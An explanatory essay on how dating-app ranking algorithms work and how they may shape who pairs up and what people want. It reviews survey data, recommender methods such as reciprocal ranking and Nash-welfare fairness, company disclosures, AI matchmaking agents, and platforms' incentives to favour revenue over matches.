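# How dating platforms' ranking algorithms affect who pairs up and what people want in a partner

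## The claim that matchmaking software reshapes preferences

Online dating platforms are websites and phone apps where people look for romantic partners by browsing other users' profiles. Suppose a woman in a large city opens one of these apps. Several thousand men on it fit her age and distance limits, but in fifteen minutes she will look at perhaps twenty profiles, which the app's software has chosen and put in order. She taps a button to "like" two of the men. One has already liked her, so they match and can now write to each other. She could not match that evening with any of the men the app didn't show her.

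A dating platform's ranking algorithm determines which profiles a user sees and in what order, usually based on how users responded to earlier profiles. Critics suspect that, besides saving people time, it changes who ends up with whom and eventually what people want in a partner, and that the company then cites satisfied users as proof that the product works. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

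### How common meeting online has become

In January 2026 the polling firm SSRS (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,012 American adults and found that 37% had used a dating site or app, and 6% were using one at the time. About half of adults under 50 had used one, compared with 20% of those aged 50 or over. Half of all users had been in a committed relationship with someone they met that way. Use seems to have levelled off. SSRS's *The Public and Online Dating 2026 Topline* (2026) gives 37% for 2024, 39% for 2025 and 37% for 2026, differences well within sampling error.

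The longest American data series on how couples meet comes from the sociologist Michael Rosenfeld and colleagues at Stanford, who ask people to describe how they met their partner and then code the answers. In *Disintermediating your friends*, Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen (2019) found that almost no heterosexual couples who met before 1995 had met online. The share rose to about 22% for couples who met in 2009 and about 39% for those who met in 2017. Among same-sex couples who met in 2017, it was about 65%. Around 2013, meeting online overtook meeting through friends, which had been the most common route for some sixty years. Phone apps accounted for at least half of the growth in meeting online between 2010 and 2017.

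Later figures from the same project are higher. According to a commentary from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, more than half of new American couples in 2021 had met online. That estimate is imprecise because the sample is small. *How Couples Meet and Stay Together 2017* (Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen, 2023) reports that the survey's last wave reached 1,722 people in the spring of 2022, and only a small share of them will have started a relationship in a given year. The estimate also includes couples who met through social media and online forums, where no dating platform ranked anyone, although *A love story* (2026), The Pudding's data essay on the same survey, attributes most online meetings to dating apps.

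Other surveys produce much smaller numbers, largely because they count all existing couples and not just new ones. YouGov (2026) polled 1,882 Britons in July and found that one in nine current or most recent relationships began on a dating app, rising to about one in five among people in their thirties. Work and mutual friends were still more common ways to meet, but almost half of current British relationships had lasted more than twenty years and so began before the apps existed. Older dating websites add another 5%, according to the trade publication Global Dating Insights. A 2022 Pew Research Center survey that also counted existing couples found similar figures in the United States, where one in ten partnered adults, and one in five of those under 30, had met their partner on a dating site or app, as This Is Tucson reported.

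*Meeting partners online is related to lower relationship satisfaction and love* (Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2025) provides the widest comparison, covering 6,646 partnered people in 50 countries. Of these, 16% had met their partner online, compared with 21% of those whose relationship began after 2010. A survey company recruited the participants from its online panels, which may inflate the figure in countries where many people have no internet access. The share of new couples who met online is probably much higher in the United States than in most of the world.

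The way couples are introduced has also changed. Of the American couples in the 2017 survey who had met online, 89% had been strangers with no personal connection. A friend or other third person helped bring about only 3.7% of the online meetings, down from 11.2% in the 2009 survey. For these couples, a company's software made the introductions that friends and relatives used to make. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that families have historically steered the young towards socially acceptable partners, so the earlier matchmakers were hardly neutral. A fair test of ranking algorithms therefore compares them with other intermediaries rather than with unrestricted choice.

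### Likeness and preference

Homogamy is the outcome in which partners share a trait such as race, education or age. Two university graduates who marry each other are homogamous in education, whatever brought them together.

Some homogamy would arise by chance, so researchers also use the term sorting for people's tendency to pair with others who match them on a trait more often than chance would produce. In a town where half the men and half the women have degrees, random pairing would produce a quarter of couples with two degrees and a quarter with none, so half of all couples would be alike. If 70% are alike, the townspeople sort by education. This can happen even if they don't care about degrees, because graduates may work mostly with other graduates.

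A stated preference is what a person says they want in a partner, whether in conversation, in a survey, or in a saved setting on an app. SSRS collects these preferences by asking users how important it is that a partner shares, for instance, their political beliefs or family values.

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a person's choices. If a man who says smoking matters to him likes the profiles of four smokers in a week, an observer might conclude that it matters less to him than he says. The observer also needs to know what alternatives he had, because those four may have been the only people near his age whom the app showed him.

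Preference change here means a lasting change in how a person values partners, as opposed to a different choice from different options. Someone who orders fish every day because their canteen has stopped serving meat may like meat as much as ever. The difficulty of telling changed preferences from changed options recurs throughout the subject.

### Why it matters who pairs with whom

Pairing affects more people than the two involved. For example, it can change the income gap between households even if nobody's wages change. Suppose two people earn $100,000 a year and two earn $30,000. If the high earners marry each other and the low earners do the same, one household has $200,000 and the other $60,000. If each high earner marries a low earner, both households have $130,000.

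Who pairs up determines much of the money, schooling and spare time in the home where children grow up, along with the languages they hear and the relatives they have. When two people of different races or religions marry, their families also have a reason to keep meeting for decades, a kind of contact between social groups that is hard to arrange by other means. A small shift in sorting across millions of couples could therefore matter a good deal, even if no user noticed anything odd about their own search.

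### The argument in five premises

The case against the platforms can be set out as five premises, the last of which is also the conclusion:

1. Ranking decides whom users can choose among.
2. This changes who pairs with whom.
3. What people see on a platform, and how others respond to them there, changes what they want.
4. The platform learns from the changed behaviour.
5. So satisfying measured preferences does not show that the system serves people.

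The first premise, that ranking affects which profiles users see, is the least controversial, but how far it holds depends on how many profiles are available. A patient user in a small town may get through all of them in a weekend, so the order will hardly matter. In a large city nobody reaches the end, and almost no one sees a profile ranked far down.

Ranking could change whom someone marries without changing the overall pattern of couples. If the twenty men in the example were replaced by twenty others of much the same age, education and background, the woman might marry a different man, but the statistics on homogamy would not change. The second premise matters to society only if ranking favours some kinds of pairing over others and the effect lasts from the first like until couples live together.

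Most of the dispute is about the claim that platforms change what people want. They could do this through exposure, meaning how often and to whom they show a profile. A man who sees hundreds of carefully photographed faces a week might come to find ordinary ones plain. The responses he gets could also change what he wants. He might lower his standards after months of silence, or raise them after getting many likes. Both effects are plausible, but either could be mistaken for a change in the options available. Suppose an app shows a woman mostly lawyers and she starts dating lawyers. Moving her to an app with a broader mix of people would show whether she still favours lawyers more than she did at the start. If she doesn't, the first app changed her choices without changing her preferences.

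The fourth premise describes a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's output alters the behaviour it later learns from. Such a loop can run without changing anyone's preferences. A woman who is shown only lawyers can like only lawyers, and software that treats her likes as her preferences will show her more of them. Users also adapt their behaviour to the software. Kowal and colleagues describe people who try different photos, prompts and swiping patterns, hoping to become more visible, and a swipe made for that purpose is weak evidence of whom the user finds attractive.

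The conclusion that satisfied preferences do not prove a benefit could hold even if the claim about changed wants is wrong, because a narrow set of options is enough to make likes a poor guide to what people would choose from a wider one. Critics sometimes overstate this conclusion, which does not prove harm. A changed preference may also be a better one, as when someone drops a rule about height that had kept them single for years.

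The conclusion also matters for preference-based alignment, which means training or judging an AI system by how well it satisfies measured human preferences. Dating platforms that rank by likes have done something similar for years, with many users and measurable consequences.

### Three causes that are easy to confuse

At least three things about a dating platform could explain differences between couples who met online and couples who met at work or through friends, and its ranking algorithm is only one of them.

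Dating platforms give users a larger pool of potential partners. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that Match.com can more easily keep up-to-date information on 10 million people than a mother or friend can on 20. A larger pool helps most when people want a partner who is hard to find, which is one reason gay men and lesbians adopted online dating early. It could change who pairs with whom even if the app showed profiles in random order.

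The interface, including its filters, may also affect who pairs up. A filter is a user setting that removes profiles before ranking, for example by age or race, and platforms differ in which ones they offer. In *The Rise of Online Dating and Heterogamous Marriages*, Hwang, de Paula and Yang (2026) list eleven platforms popular in the United States, whose filters they checked by hand in 2022. Nine let users filter by race or ethnicity, but three of those offered this only to paying subscribers. Tinder had no filter for race or education, so its users had to swipe through many profiles to find the sort of person they wanted. Hinge let anyone filter by race, but its education filter was a paid feature. If Hinge users paired within their own race more often than Tinder users, the race filter could explain the difference even if ranking had no effect.

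The ranking algorithm orders the profiles in the pool that pass the filters. This is harder than recommending films because the interest has to be mutual. *Effects of Online Dating Apps on Marital and Health Outcomes* (2026) names algorithmic matching and the larger pool as two distinct ways in which platforms might make the search for a partner more efficient. The cleanest way to isolate the effect of ranking is to keep the users, the pool and the filters the same and change only the order of the profiles. Comparing people who met online with people who did not doesn't hold those other factors constant.

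Another weakness of such comparisons is that people choose whether and where to date online. Hwang and colleagues stress that users may pick a platform that suits their existing preferences. Someone determined to marry within their faith may join a site because it has a religion filter, and the site will then seem to have caused a same-faith marriage that the person already wanted.

The Cato Institute reports that Bumble plans to replace swiping with AI-based matchmaking in some markets. This may change where the interface ends and the ranking begins, because users with no profiles to swipe through would depend even more on what the software selects.

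### What can be measured

Pairing leaves more records than most things that recommendation software might influence. A video service records what people watch, but no public records track how the videos affect their opinions. A dating platform stores each profile it shows, each like and each message. Governments record marriages and divorces, and large household surveys such as the American Community Survey record the race, education and age of both spouses. Researchers can therefore look for an effect both in users' first choices on a platform and in the make-up of a country's marriages.

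Much less is recorded about what happens between messaging and marriage. Rosenfeld (2025) points out in *Singleness and The Pandemic Dating Recession* that informal relationships between people who do not live together leave no official record. The US census did not separate unmarried partners from roommates until 1990, and most first dates go unrecorded. Dating companies hold the data on likes and messages, while the state holds the marriage records, and a researcher with access to one can seldom link it to the other.

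## How a platform decides whom to show

A platform narrows several thousand people to the twenty profiles on a user's screen in four steps. First, filters determine who is eligible. A model then predicts how likely each person in a pair is to like the other, and the software combines the two predictions into a score. Finally, limits on how many profiles a person is shown, or is willing to look at, determine how much the score matters. Researchers have published detailed versions of each step, including the equations. Dating companies describe theirs only in outline, so outsiders know much more about how such a system can work than about what Tinder, Hinge or Bumble does.

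### From filters to a ranked list

Filters often work in both directions. Hinge users can mark a preference as a "dealbreaker", and Hinge shows two people to each other only if each meets the other's dealbreakers. Suppose 4,000 men live near enough to a woman, half of them meet her dealbreakers, and she meets the dealbreakers of half of those. Hinge then has 1,000 men left to rank for her. Hinge also hides anyone who answers "prefer not to say" about family plans from every user with a dealbreaker on that subject. Preferences not marked as dealbreakers only influence whom a user is most likely to see.

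Meta's *Facebook Dating AI system* (2025) describes how Facebook Dating gathers profiles, scores them, and then removes those that don't fit the user's settings. Most of the removal happens in this last step, but the user would see the same list if it happened earlier.

The platform then predicts who will like whom. Suppose the woman, A, has two men in her pool, B and C. The model estimates that A would like B with probability 0.6 if she looked at his profile, and that B would like her with probability 0.1. If the two decisions are independent, their chance of a match is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. A would like C with probability 0.3, and he would like her with probability 0.4, so their chance of a match is 0.12. Software that ranks people by the chance of a match, a method called reciprocal recommendation, puts C first, although A is more likely to like B.

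Besides multiplication, *MODE* (Tomita, 2026) lists several other ways researchers have tried to combine the two figures, including the ordinary average and the harmonic mean, which stays low if either number is low. In this example, the ordinary average is 0.35 for both men, so it can't separate a promising pair from a lopsided one. The harmonic mean is 0.17 for B and 0.34 for C. RECON, a dating recommender published in 2010, used the harmonic mean. According to the blogger nsokolsky, in *How dating app algorithms (likely) work in 2026*, RECON raised the success rate of the top ten suggestions from 23% to 42%, compared with ranking by one side's interest alone.

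The last step is whether the user looks at a profile. Researchers usually assume that the chance of this depends on the profile's place in the list. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (Tomita and Yokoyama, 2026) uses two versions of this assumption. In one, a user always looks at the first profile, but looks at the second profile 50% of the time and the tenth 10% of the time. In the other, the chance falls more slowly, and the user looks at the tenth profile about 29% of the time.

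Under the steeper version, if both men will see A's profile, putting C first and B second gives her 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15 expected matches. The reverse order gives 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12, so the order alone can raise her expected matches by a quarter. A daily limit on profiles has a harsher effect, because if A could see only C, B would have no chance that day.

### Predicting a like

A has never seen B, so the software estimates the 0.6 from other people's behaviour. Collaborative filtering predicts one user's taste from the tastes of similar users. If another woman has liked B and many of the same men as A, the software raises its estimate of the chance that A will like him. The method needs no information about B's face or job. Applied to the men's likes, it also estimates how B would respond to A.

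Matrix factorisation does this for many users at once. The data can be laid out as a table with a row for every woman and a column for every man, with a 1 where she liked him and a 0 where she passed. Nearly every cell is blank, because each woman has seen only a small fraction of the men. To fill the blanks, the software gives every user a short list of numbers and adjusts the lists until combining a woman's with a man's reproduces the known 1s and 0s as closely as possible.

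Suppose each person has two numbers. Woman A has 0.9 and 0.2, and man B has 0.6 and 0.3. To predict A's response to B, the software multiplies their first numbers, multiplies their second numbers, and adds the results: 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.60. For man C, who has 0.3 and 0.15, the total is 0.30. The software predicts men's responses to women in the same way, using a second table of the men's past responses. Tomita estimated tastes on a real dating platform with this method, using a procedure called alternating least squares, which holds one side's numbers fixed while it solves for the other side's, then swaps and repeats.

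Nobody decides what each number stands for. One might track a taste for outdoor photos, for a certain age, or, if users' likes divide along racial lines, for a certain race. Such software can therefore reproduce a racial pattern in its users' choices without storing anyone's race.

The predictions are only as good as the record of likes. Tomita and Yokoyama had to pick users with unusually many interactions because the full table was too sparse to train on. How people use the app also affects the predictions. Hinge warns users that skipping a profile too quickly may lead its system to treat that person "and others like them" as a poor match. The system also learns little from someone who likes almost everybody or almost nobody.

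### Other users' lists

Scoring each pair separately doesn't account for the lists that everyone else gets. If C appeals to many women, he will be near the top of many lists, and he can't talk to all of them. Researchers call this concentration popularity bias. A platform could limit how often it shows him, as researchers have tried in Japan. It could also choose all the lists together, as two methods do. One was first published in 2024 and extended in 2026, and the other was new in 2026.

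Tomita and Yokoyama start from a conflict between producing the most matches and ranking people fairly. Suppose two men want to match with the same woman. She would certainly like the first man and would like the second with probability 0.9, but she looks at the second profile in her list only half the time. Always putting the first man on top gives him 1 expected match and the second man 0.45, for a total of 1.45. Giving each man the top place half the time gives them 0.75 and 0.675, for a total of 1.425. The second man's expected matches rise by half, while the platform loses less than 2% of its total.

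The paper uses a definition of fairness from economics. One user "envies" another if they would expect more matches after taking the other's places in everybody's lists, whatever they actually feel. To reduce envy, the method maximises Nash social welfare, which is the product of users' expected matches rather than their sum. This favours balance, because one very low number makes the whole product small. For the two men, the product is 0.45 when the first is always on top and about 0.51 when they take turns. The full method alternates between the two sides of the market, improving the product for each until the lists settle.

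For a test on real tastes, Tomita and Yokoyama took 200 men and 200 women from a Japanese dating platform, estimated the chance of interest for every pair, and simulated the matches that different lists would produce. These are the results under the gentler assumption about attention:

| How the software orders the lists | Expected matches | Envious pairs |
|---|---|---|
| By the viewer's own predicted interest | 60.1 | 4,511 |
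| By the product of both sides' interest | 106.0 | 1,373 |
| To maximise total matches | 111.4 | 765 |
| To maximise Nash social welfare | 90.4 | 45 |

The largest gain came from taking both sides' interest into account at all. Showing people whom they were most likely to like produced little more than half as many matches as the product rule. Nash social welfare nearly eliminated envy but produced 19% fewer matches than the match-maximising lists. That is a large loss given how rare envy already was. With 200 people on each side, one person could envy another of the same sex in 79,600 ways, and the match-maximising lists produced envy in under 1% of them.

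Inequality in the number of matches fell as well. The Gini index, which runs from 0 when everyone gets the same number to 1 when one person gets them all, dropped from 0.52 to 0.38 on one side and from 0.60 to 0.48 on the other. The method lost more matches on data from speed-dating events with about 270 people on each side, where a faster, approximate version produced 132 expected matches, compared with 180 for the best alternative. A platform that finds this loss too large can choose an intermediate balance with an adjustable version that the paper also provides.

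Tomita's MODE focuses on whether each user has the best possible list, given what everyone else receives. A can see her own list, which affects her matches directly, but she can't see the competition in a man's inbox, through which other women's lists affect her indirectly. Tomita argues that a poor list of her own will annoy A, because it means that the platform has sacrificed her chances for someone else's.

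In the example of B and C, suppose C sorts his incoming likes by his interest in the sender, and he prefers two other women to A, each of whom will like him with probability 0.8. He reads the first like in his inbox with probability 1, the second with probability 1/2 and the third with probability 1/3. A's like then has about a 41% chance of being read, which cuts her chance of a match with C from 0.12 to about 0.05. If B has no such queue, her chance with him is still 0.06, so B moves to the top of her list. MODE calculates this for every user and re-sorts all the lists. The new lists change who is competing for whom, so it repeats the process until the lists stop changing or begin to cycle.

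Tomita tested MODE on about 1,000 users of each gender from one urban area of a large dating platform. MODE produced over 10% more expected matches than any other method that gives each user a single fixed list. In a sample of 200 users of each gender, it fell slightly short of two methods that optimize the total number of matches and draw lists at random with calculated probabilities. Those methods were too slow for the larger sample. On an artificial market with 150 people on one side and 100 on the other, they took more than ten hours, while MODE took a few seconds. Focusing on each user's interest therefore lost few matches and made the problem small enough to solve.

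MODE's guarantee covers only the people who send the first like, and it is approximate. About 10% of these people in the artificial markets could still have done slightly better with a different list. The platform asked Tomita to report its results only relative to a simple baseline, so the actual number of matches isn't public.

Both papers count simulated matches, treat tastes as fixed, and report no results from a live platform. Real users' behaviour changes with their recent experiences, so an algorithm by Rios, Saban and Zheng also accounts for how many matches a user has recently had.

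### What Tinder, Hinge and Bumble disclose

Tinder once gave every user a hidden desirability score, called an Elo score after the system that rates chess players. The score rose most when a highly rated person liked the user. According to Engadget's *Tinder ditches its hidden desirability scores* (2019), Jonathan Badeen, a Tinder vice-president, had compared it to the video game Warcraft, in which beating a strong player earns more points than beating a weak one. Users with higher scores presumably saw more attractive people.

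Tinder now calls Elo "old news" and says that its technology no longer relies on it. According to its help page, the system gives most weight to whether people are active on the app at the same time. It also considers distance, shared interests and similar photos, so a user who likes pictures of people at festivals will see more of them. But the page says that Tinder also adjusts what users see according to how often their profile, and all the profiles in their area, get likes and "nopes", which is the same information that was behind the Elo score.

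A single score would rank everyone in the same order for every user. A newer model can combine popularity with the tastes of the person looking, but nobody outside Tinder can tell how much this changes the ranking. Mozilla's *Tinder* (2024), a privacy review by the foundation behind Firefox, points out that the $499-a-month Tinder Select subscription promised exposure to the app's most "sought after profiles". That seems inconsistent with the company's claim that it doesn't rank people by desirability.

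Tinder also says that its algorithm doesn't track ethnicity, religion or social status. That may well be true of the data it stores, but its recommendations could still depend on those traits, because likes and photos can carry information about them.

Hinge has been more open about aiming for mutual interest. In January 2024 Justin McLeod, its founder and then chief executive, denied that the app had an "attractiveness score". Fortune (2024) reported that, according to a spokesperson, Hinge combined machine learning on users' past likes with the Gale–Shapley algorithm, a 1962 procedure that also helps assign new doctors to hospitals. In its basic form, each person on one side proposes to their first choice. Each person on the other side keeps the best proposal so far and rejects the rest, and those rejected propose to their next choice. When the proposals stop, no two people would both prefer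 each other to the partners they have. The procedure gives each person one partner, but Hinge shows each user many profiles, and the company hasn't explained how it adapted the procedure to do this.

In 2025 Hinge introduced a recommendation system that uses deep learning, meaning large neural networks, to predict whom a user might like and who is likely to like them back. Hinge doesn't mention Gale–Shapley in its current explanation, but says that free users can set preferences for age, distance, ethnicity, religion and relationship type, while preferences for height, family plans, lifestyle habits and politics require a subscription. On a separate page about automated profiling, Hinge says its matching algorithm uses likes, skips, matches and "who you might exchange phone numbers with", so the system takes in some evidence of what happens after a match.

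Bumble discloses the least of the three. It rebuilt its matching software in 2021 to learn from customers' past behaviour, according to Axios' *Austin-based Bumble revamps matchmaking algorithm* (2021). Its terms of May 2026, which the monitoring service ConductAtlas copied in *Recommender System and Matching Algorithms*, refer readers to the privacy policy for the "main parameters". The policy lists four inputs: profile information, activity on the app, whether the user has verified their photo, and device location. It doesn't explain how much each input counts, and "activity on the app" could cover almost anything a user does there.

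Meta says Facebook Dating predicts how likely a user is to like a profile, spend time looking at it, and exchange messages with the person. It also confirms that these predictions depend partly on how often other people like or pass on the profile, so popularity matters even for a user with unusual tastes. Users can also choose "Not sorted" to see profiles in random order.

None of these companies publishes the formula that turns its predictions into a ranking, the weight of each input, or how exposure varies among its users. nsokolsky guesses that the major apps multiply the two users' probabilities of liking each other by the probability of a useful interaction, such as a long conversation or an exchange of contact details. Hinge's interest in phone numbers fits this guess but doesn't confirm it.

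### AI matchmakers

Since 2025 some dating companies have been moving away from swiping. Bumble plans to introduce AI matchmaking, and Ticong, Abdullahi and colleagues (2026) report that Tinder is using AI to change how it presents matches. Start-ups have gone further by building their services around a language model (the kind of software that runs chatbots) that interviews people about what they want.

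The South China Morning Post's *No more swiping* (2026) follows Marie Lansley, a San Francisco resident who tried a dating app called Known. An AI voice talked to her for about fifteen minutes about her upbringing, education, past relationships and what she was looking for. Weeks later the app offered her one man, with a written summary of why they might be compatible, and asked for US$15 to arrange a meeting. He wasn't her type, and she was reluctant to pay.

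One disappointed customer proves little about the quality of the matches. Unlike an ordinary app, this design relies on what people say about themselves, so it can make a prediction for someone who has never liked a profile. It can also take into account wishes that no filter covers, such as wanting someone whose divorce was amicable. But it loses much of the evidence from behaviour, and Lansley's interview evidently did not capture something that she could judge from his profile.

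The lists also differ in length. A user with twenty profiles can make up for a poor ranking by scrolling past the first few, while a user who gets one profile every few weeks can only accept or refuse it. The written rationale may also affect how the user sees the person, since it gives reasons to like them before they meet.

### Agents that act for a user

Language models can also act as AI agents, which message other people on a user's behalf. An agent might open a conversation, screen the other person, or exchange information with that person's agent before the two people speak. A match then also depends on both people accepting the agent.

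*Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of users of the dating platform Fledge.Love. Late in 2025, the platform showed users mock-ups of an agent and asked seven questions about it. Of the 2,617 people who responded, 2,385 used the Russian form and the rest used an English one. Four questions were about having an agent of one's own, and three were about dealing with agents in conversation, including somebody else's. The same people answered both kinds of question, so a difference between the two can't come from comparing different groups.

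Of the respondents, 40.7% were more willing to send an AI agent than to engage with someone else's, while only 2.1% were more willing to engage with one than to send one. Another 36.1% rejected both, and 11.0% fully accepted both. Leshchikova and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate how receptive people must be to AI agents in general before they will agree to a particular use. Engaging with someone else's agent required about 0.7 standard deviations more receptivity than sending one's own. In a distinct group of about a quarter of users, 98% wanted to try an agent or might try one, but only 10% would fully engage with one that contacted them.

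To see what this would mean for a platform, the study paired senders and receivers at random. If only the most definite answers count, the average chance of sending an agent was 0.38 and the average chance of engaging with one was 0.116. Multiplying these, as with the two likes, means that one person sends an agent and the other responds to it in 4.4% of pairs. Counting each "might" as half a yes raises this to 12.8%. Women were less receptive than men, so agents sent by men to women led to engagement least often, in 8.4% of contacts, compared with 13.4% for agents sent by women to men.

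A platform could respond by letting people send an agent only if they would be reasonably willing to deal with one themselves. In the simulation, this rule excluded 65% of likely senders and cut successful contacts by more than half. The platform could instead direct agents to the quarter of users most open to them, which in the simulation raised engagement from 11.6% to 39.4% of contacts. This second option would also rank users, with tolerance for software as one of the traits used to determine who hears from whom.

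Dislike of AI in general doesn't explain the reluctance. In a second survey of 2,894 users in the spring of 2026, about 80% were interested in an AI-written description of how compatible a couple might be, and 62% were interested in AI tips on what to write to a match. People who felt bad about stalled matches were more open to agents, while those whose matches usually led to conversations were less open.

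These answers came from volunteers on one platform responding to mock-ups, and people may behave differently once an agent actually writes to them. The wording could also explain part of the gap, since only the question about sending described an agent that talks "while you are away". Leshchikova and colleagues suggest an experiment that keeps the wording the same and varies only who sends the agent. The 19-to-1 imbalance could well shrink in such a test, but it is unlikely to disappear.

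## What the ranking is built to maximise

Most published methods for ranking dating profiles maximise the expected number of matches. A company could instead maximise likes, revenue or lasting relationships, and the same predictions would produce different lists.

A company that wanted to maximise likes would show everyone its most striking profiles, whether or not those people ever liked anyone back. To maximise matches, it would show users people who are likely to like them back. To maximise revenue, it would favour whatever keeps people paying, such as a profile that tempts a user to buy a message or renew for another month. To maximise lasting relationships, it might introduce two people with unremarkable photos who would get on well, even if it then earned nothing more from either of them.

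Lasting relationships are the hardest of these to measure. People delete the app when they find a partner, but also when they give up or move to a rival, and the company's records may look much the same in all three cases. Relationships also take months to form, and a company comparing two versions of its ranking will want an answer sooner.

Relationships are also rare. *Essays on Contemporary Matching and Allocation Problems* (Çeldir, 2023) describes a large South Korean platform that showed men about 18.3 million profiles over fifteen months. The men sent about 435,000 messages and women accepted 9% of them, so it took roughly 460 profiles to start one conversation. Relationships must have been rarer still. Software learns poorly from such rare events, so platforms train it on something earlier and more common. Hinge uses exchanged phone numbers, which are closer to a relationship than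 likes are, but people who swap numbers may never meet.

A substitute measure, such as likes, becomes misleading once the ranking can increase it without increasing what it stands for. Showing a popular woman to ten thousand more men will bring in many likes, but she has time for only a limited number of dates.

### Popular users and paid messages

The Korean platform recommends two people a day to each user, at first showing only their photo, age and home area. The user pays to open a full profile and pays again to send a message. The recipient can accept for free, and the two can then chat. The company therefore earns money from attempts at contact, whether or not they succeed.

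Çeldir, Cho and Hwang (2024), in *Popularity Bias in Online Dating Platforms*, study whom this platform's software recommends and who gains from it. Their data cover more than 240,000 users for a period of three months, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Popularity Matters More than Compatibility on Dating Apps* (2023), or fifteen months, according to the dissertation. Users rate the people they see from 1 to 5. People received 64% more recommendations for each extra point in their average rating, after allowing for gender, age, region, religion, smoking, time on the platform and name verification.

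The analysis doesn't account for how often people log in. It also can't show that the software uses the ratings, because software that predicts each user's taste will often recommend people most users like.

The extra exposure goes to people who are less likely to respond. Women with above-average ratings accepted 7.8% of the messages they received, compared with 13% for other women. Men with above-average ratings accepted 38.7%, compared with 45.2% for other men.

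To work out when a company would favour popular users anyway, the study models the platform as a game in three stages. First, the platform decides what share of the women it shows to men are popular. Each man then sends a paid message to a woman he sees if

*chance that she accepts × value of the match ≥ value of his alternatives + price of the message.*

Finally, a woman accepts a message if the value of the match is at least the value of her alternatives plus a burden that grows with the number of messages she has received. Women can also write to men, under similar rules.

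The value of a match has a random part, which represents personal taste, plus a bonus, *q*, between 0 and 1, if the woman is popular. Popular women also tend to have better alternatives, and *α*, also between 0 and 1, measures how much more selective this makes them.

A company that maximises revenue shows popular women more often when *α* is below 2/(2*q* + 1). If *q* is 0.8, the limit is about 0.77. Above the limit, men expect rejection so often that they write more readily to other women, and the company earns more by showing those women instead. If *q* is below 0.5, *α* cannot reach the limit, so the company always favours popular women.

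Women's selectivity matters more to a company that maximises matches than to one that maximises revenue from messages, because it both discourages men from writing and leads women to refuse the messages they receive. Suppose men write to 12% of the popular women they see and 8% of the others. A thousand recommendations then produce 120 paid messages if the women are popular and 80 if they are not. If popular women accept 5% of messages and the others accept 10%, the result is 6 matches for the popular women and 8 for the others, so showing popular women more often would raise revenue but reduce matches. If popular women accepted 8%, they would have 9.6 matches, and showing them more often would increase both. Both kinds of company have a reason to spread exposure more equally, because people become pickier as they receive more messages.

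Çeldir also simulated the platform, using a model trained on users' past decisions to predict what each person would do. The revenue rule ranked people by the chance that the user would open their profile and send a message. The match rule multiplied this by the chance that the message would be accepted, and the "unbiased" rule picked people at random.

| Profiles shown | Ranking rule | Messages sent | Matches | Share of profiles that were popular |
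|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, to men | Revenue | 561,462 | 81,295 | 69% |
| Women, to men | Matches | 453,686 | 111,845 | 52% |
| Women, to men | Random | 242,881 | 35,887 | 45% |
| Men, to women | Revenue | 99,870 | 44,793 | 68% |
| Men, to women | Matches | 97,799 | 45,443 | 66% |
| Men, to women | Random | 36,089 | 16,316 | 43% |

In the simulation, the revenue rule and the match rule gave almost the same results when the platform showed men to women. When it showed women to men, the revenue rule produced 24% more messages but 27% fewer matches. Çeldir attributes the difference to selectivity, since popular women were 70% more selective than other women, while popular men were only 19% more selective than other men. The published article concludes that revenue and matches are "not necessarily at odds", though they were at odds in this simulation when the platform showed women to men.

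Random recommendations did worst on both counts. They produced 59% fewer matches than the revenue rule and 67% fewer than the match rule. The model predicts a loss of this kind when messages take little effort to evaluate. But the random rule also ignored the software's predictions of individual taste, so the simulation greatly overstates the loss from treating unpopular users more equally. Tomita and Yokoyama's fairer lists, which kept those predictions, lost far fewer matches.

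Popular people were also over-represented under the match rule, especially among men. A platform that favours popular users could therefore be pursuing either revenue or matches.

### When delay pays

The main version of that game is played once, so the platform loses nothing when a couple leaves. In *(Mis-)Matchmaker* (2024), the economist Jana Gieselmann instead models a single platform that collects a payment, or shows advertisements, in every period that a user stays. The platform knows exactly how desirable each user is, and everyone agrees on who is desirable. Each period, it shows every active user one person. If both accept, they leave as a couple, and otherwise they pay again and keep looking.

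Each partner in a couple gets a benefit equal to the product of their two desirability scores. Suppose highly desirable users score 2 and the rest score 1. Partners then get 4 each if both are highly desirable, 2 each if only one is, and 1 each if neither is. Suppose also that everyone pays 0.5 per period and, for simplicity, that nobody leaves without a partner.

If the platform pairs equally desirable users, everyone leaves after one period, having paid 0.5. It can earn more by showing highly desirable users someone equally desirable only a quarter of the time. They then search for four periods on average and pay 2, which leaves them 4 − 2 = 2. They would get the same by accepting a less desirable person, so they are just willing to keep searching. Less desirable users meet one another half the time and meet highly desirable users, who turn them down, the other half. They pay 1 on average,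 which is all their match is worth. The numbers balance if three less desirable users join for every highly desirable one.

A company can do this only if it can tell the two groups apart. Without information about users, it would have to pair them at random and would usually earn less. Better data can therefore lead to worse recommendations, even though the company could use the same data to find everyone a partner at once.

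The incentive to delay disappears if the company can charge each user what a match is worth to them. In the example, it could charge highly desirable users 4 and the others 1, match them all in the first period, and earn more than it would by stalling. Gieselmann's revised *(Mis-)Matchmaker* (2025) gives three reasons why this may not happen. First, a company may have to charge everyone the same price or keep prices low. Apple, for instance, caps a single in-app purchase at $999.99, while traditional matchmakers charge more than ten times as much. Second, the company may earn more from advertising. Third, some users may overestimate how desirable they are.

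Overconfident users are especially profitable. They turn down people like themselves, and the people they want turn them down, so they keep paying until they quit. In Gieselmann's 2024 example, a quarter of new users are highly desirable and users have a 5% chance of quitting in each period. Charging by the period earns more than charging personalised fees up front if at least 4.7% of users are overconfident. The 2025 version lets the company set different fees for the two groups, and its formula gives a lower threshold of about 1.9%.

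In the model, when the two groups join in more equal numbers, the platform gets some highly desirable users to settle for less desirable partners. A platform pursuing profit would then make couples less alike in desirability, and Gieselmann notes that dating apps could help reduce inequality between households.

### Competition, reputation and people who quit

The model has no rival platform. Gieselmann defends this by noting that Match Group owns Tinder, Hinge, OkCupid, Plenty of Fish and Match, and by citing an experiment suggesting that users see even Tinder and Bumble as almost independent products. But people can keep several apps on one phone, so a rival that found them partners faster could win them over quite easily. However, Çeldir cites a 2018 model by Wu and colleagues in which competition can weaken a platform's incentive to give its best recommendations.

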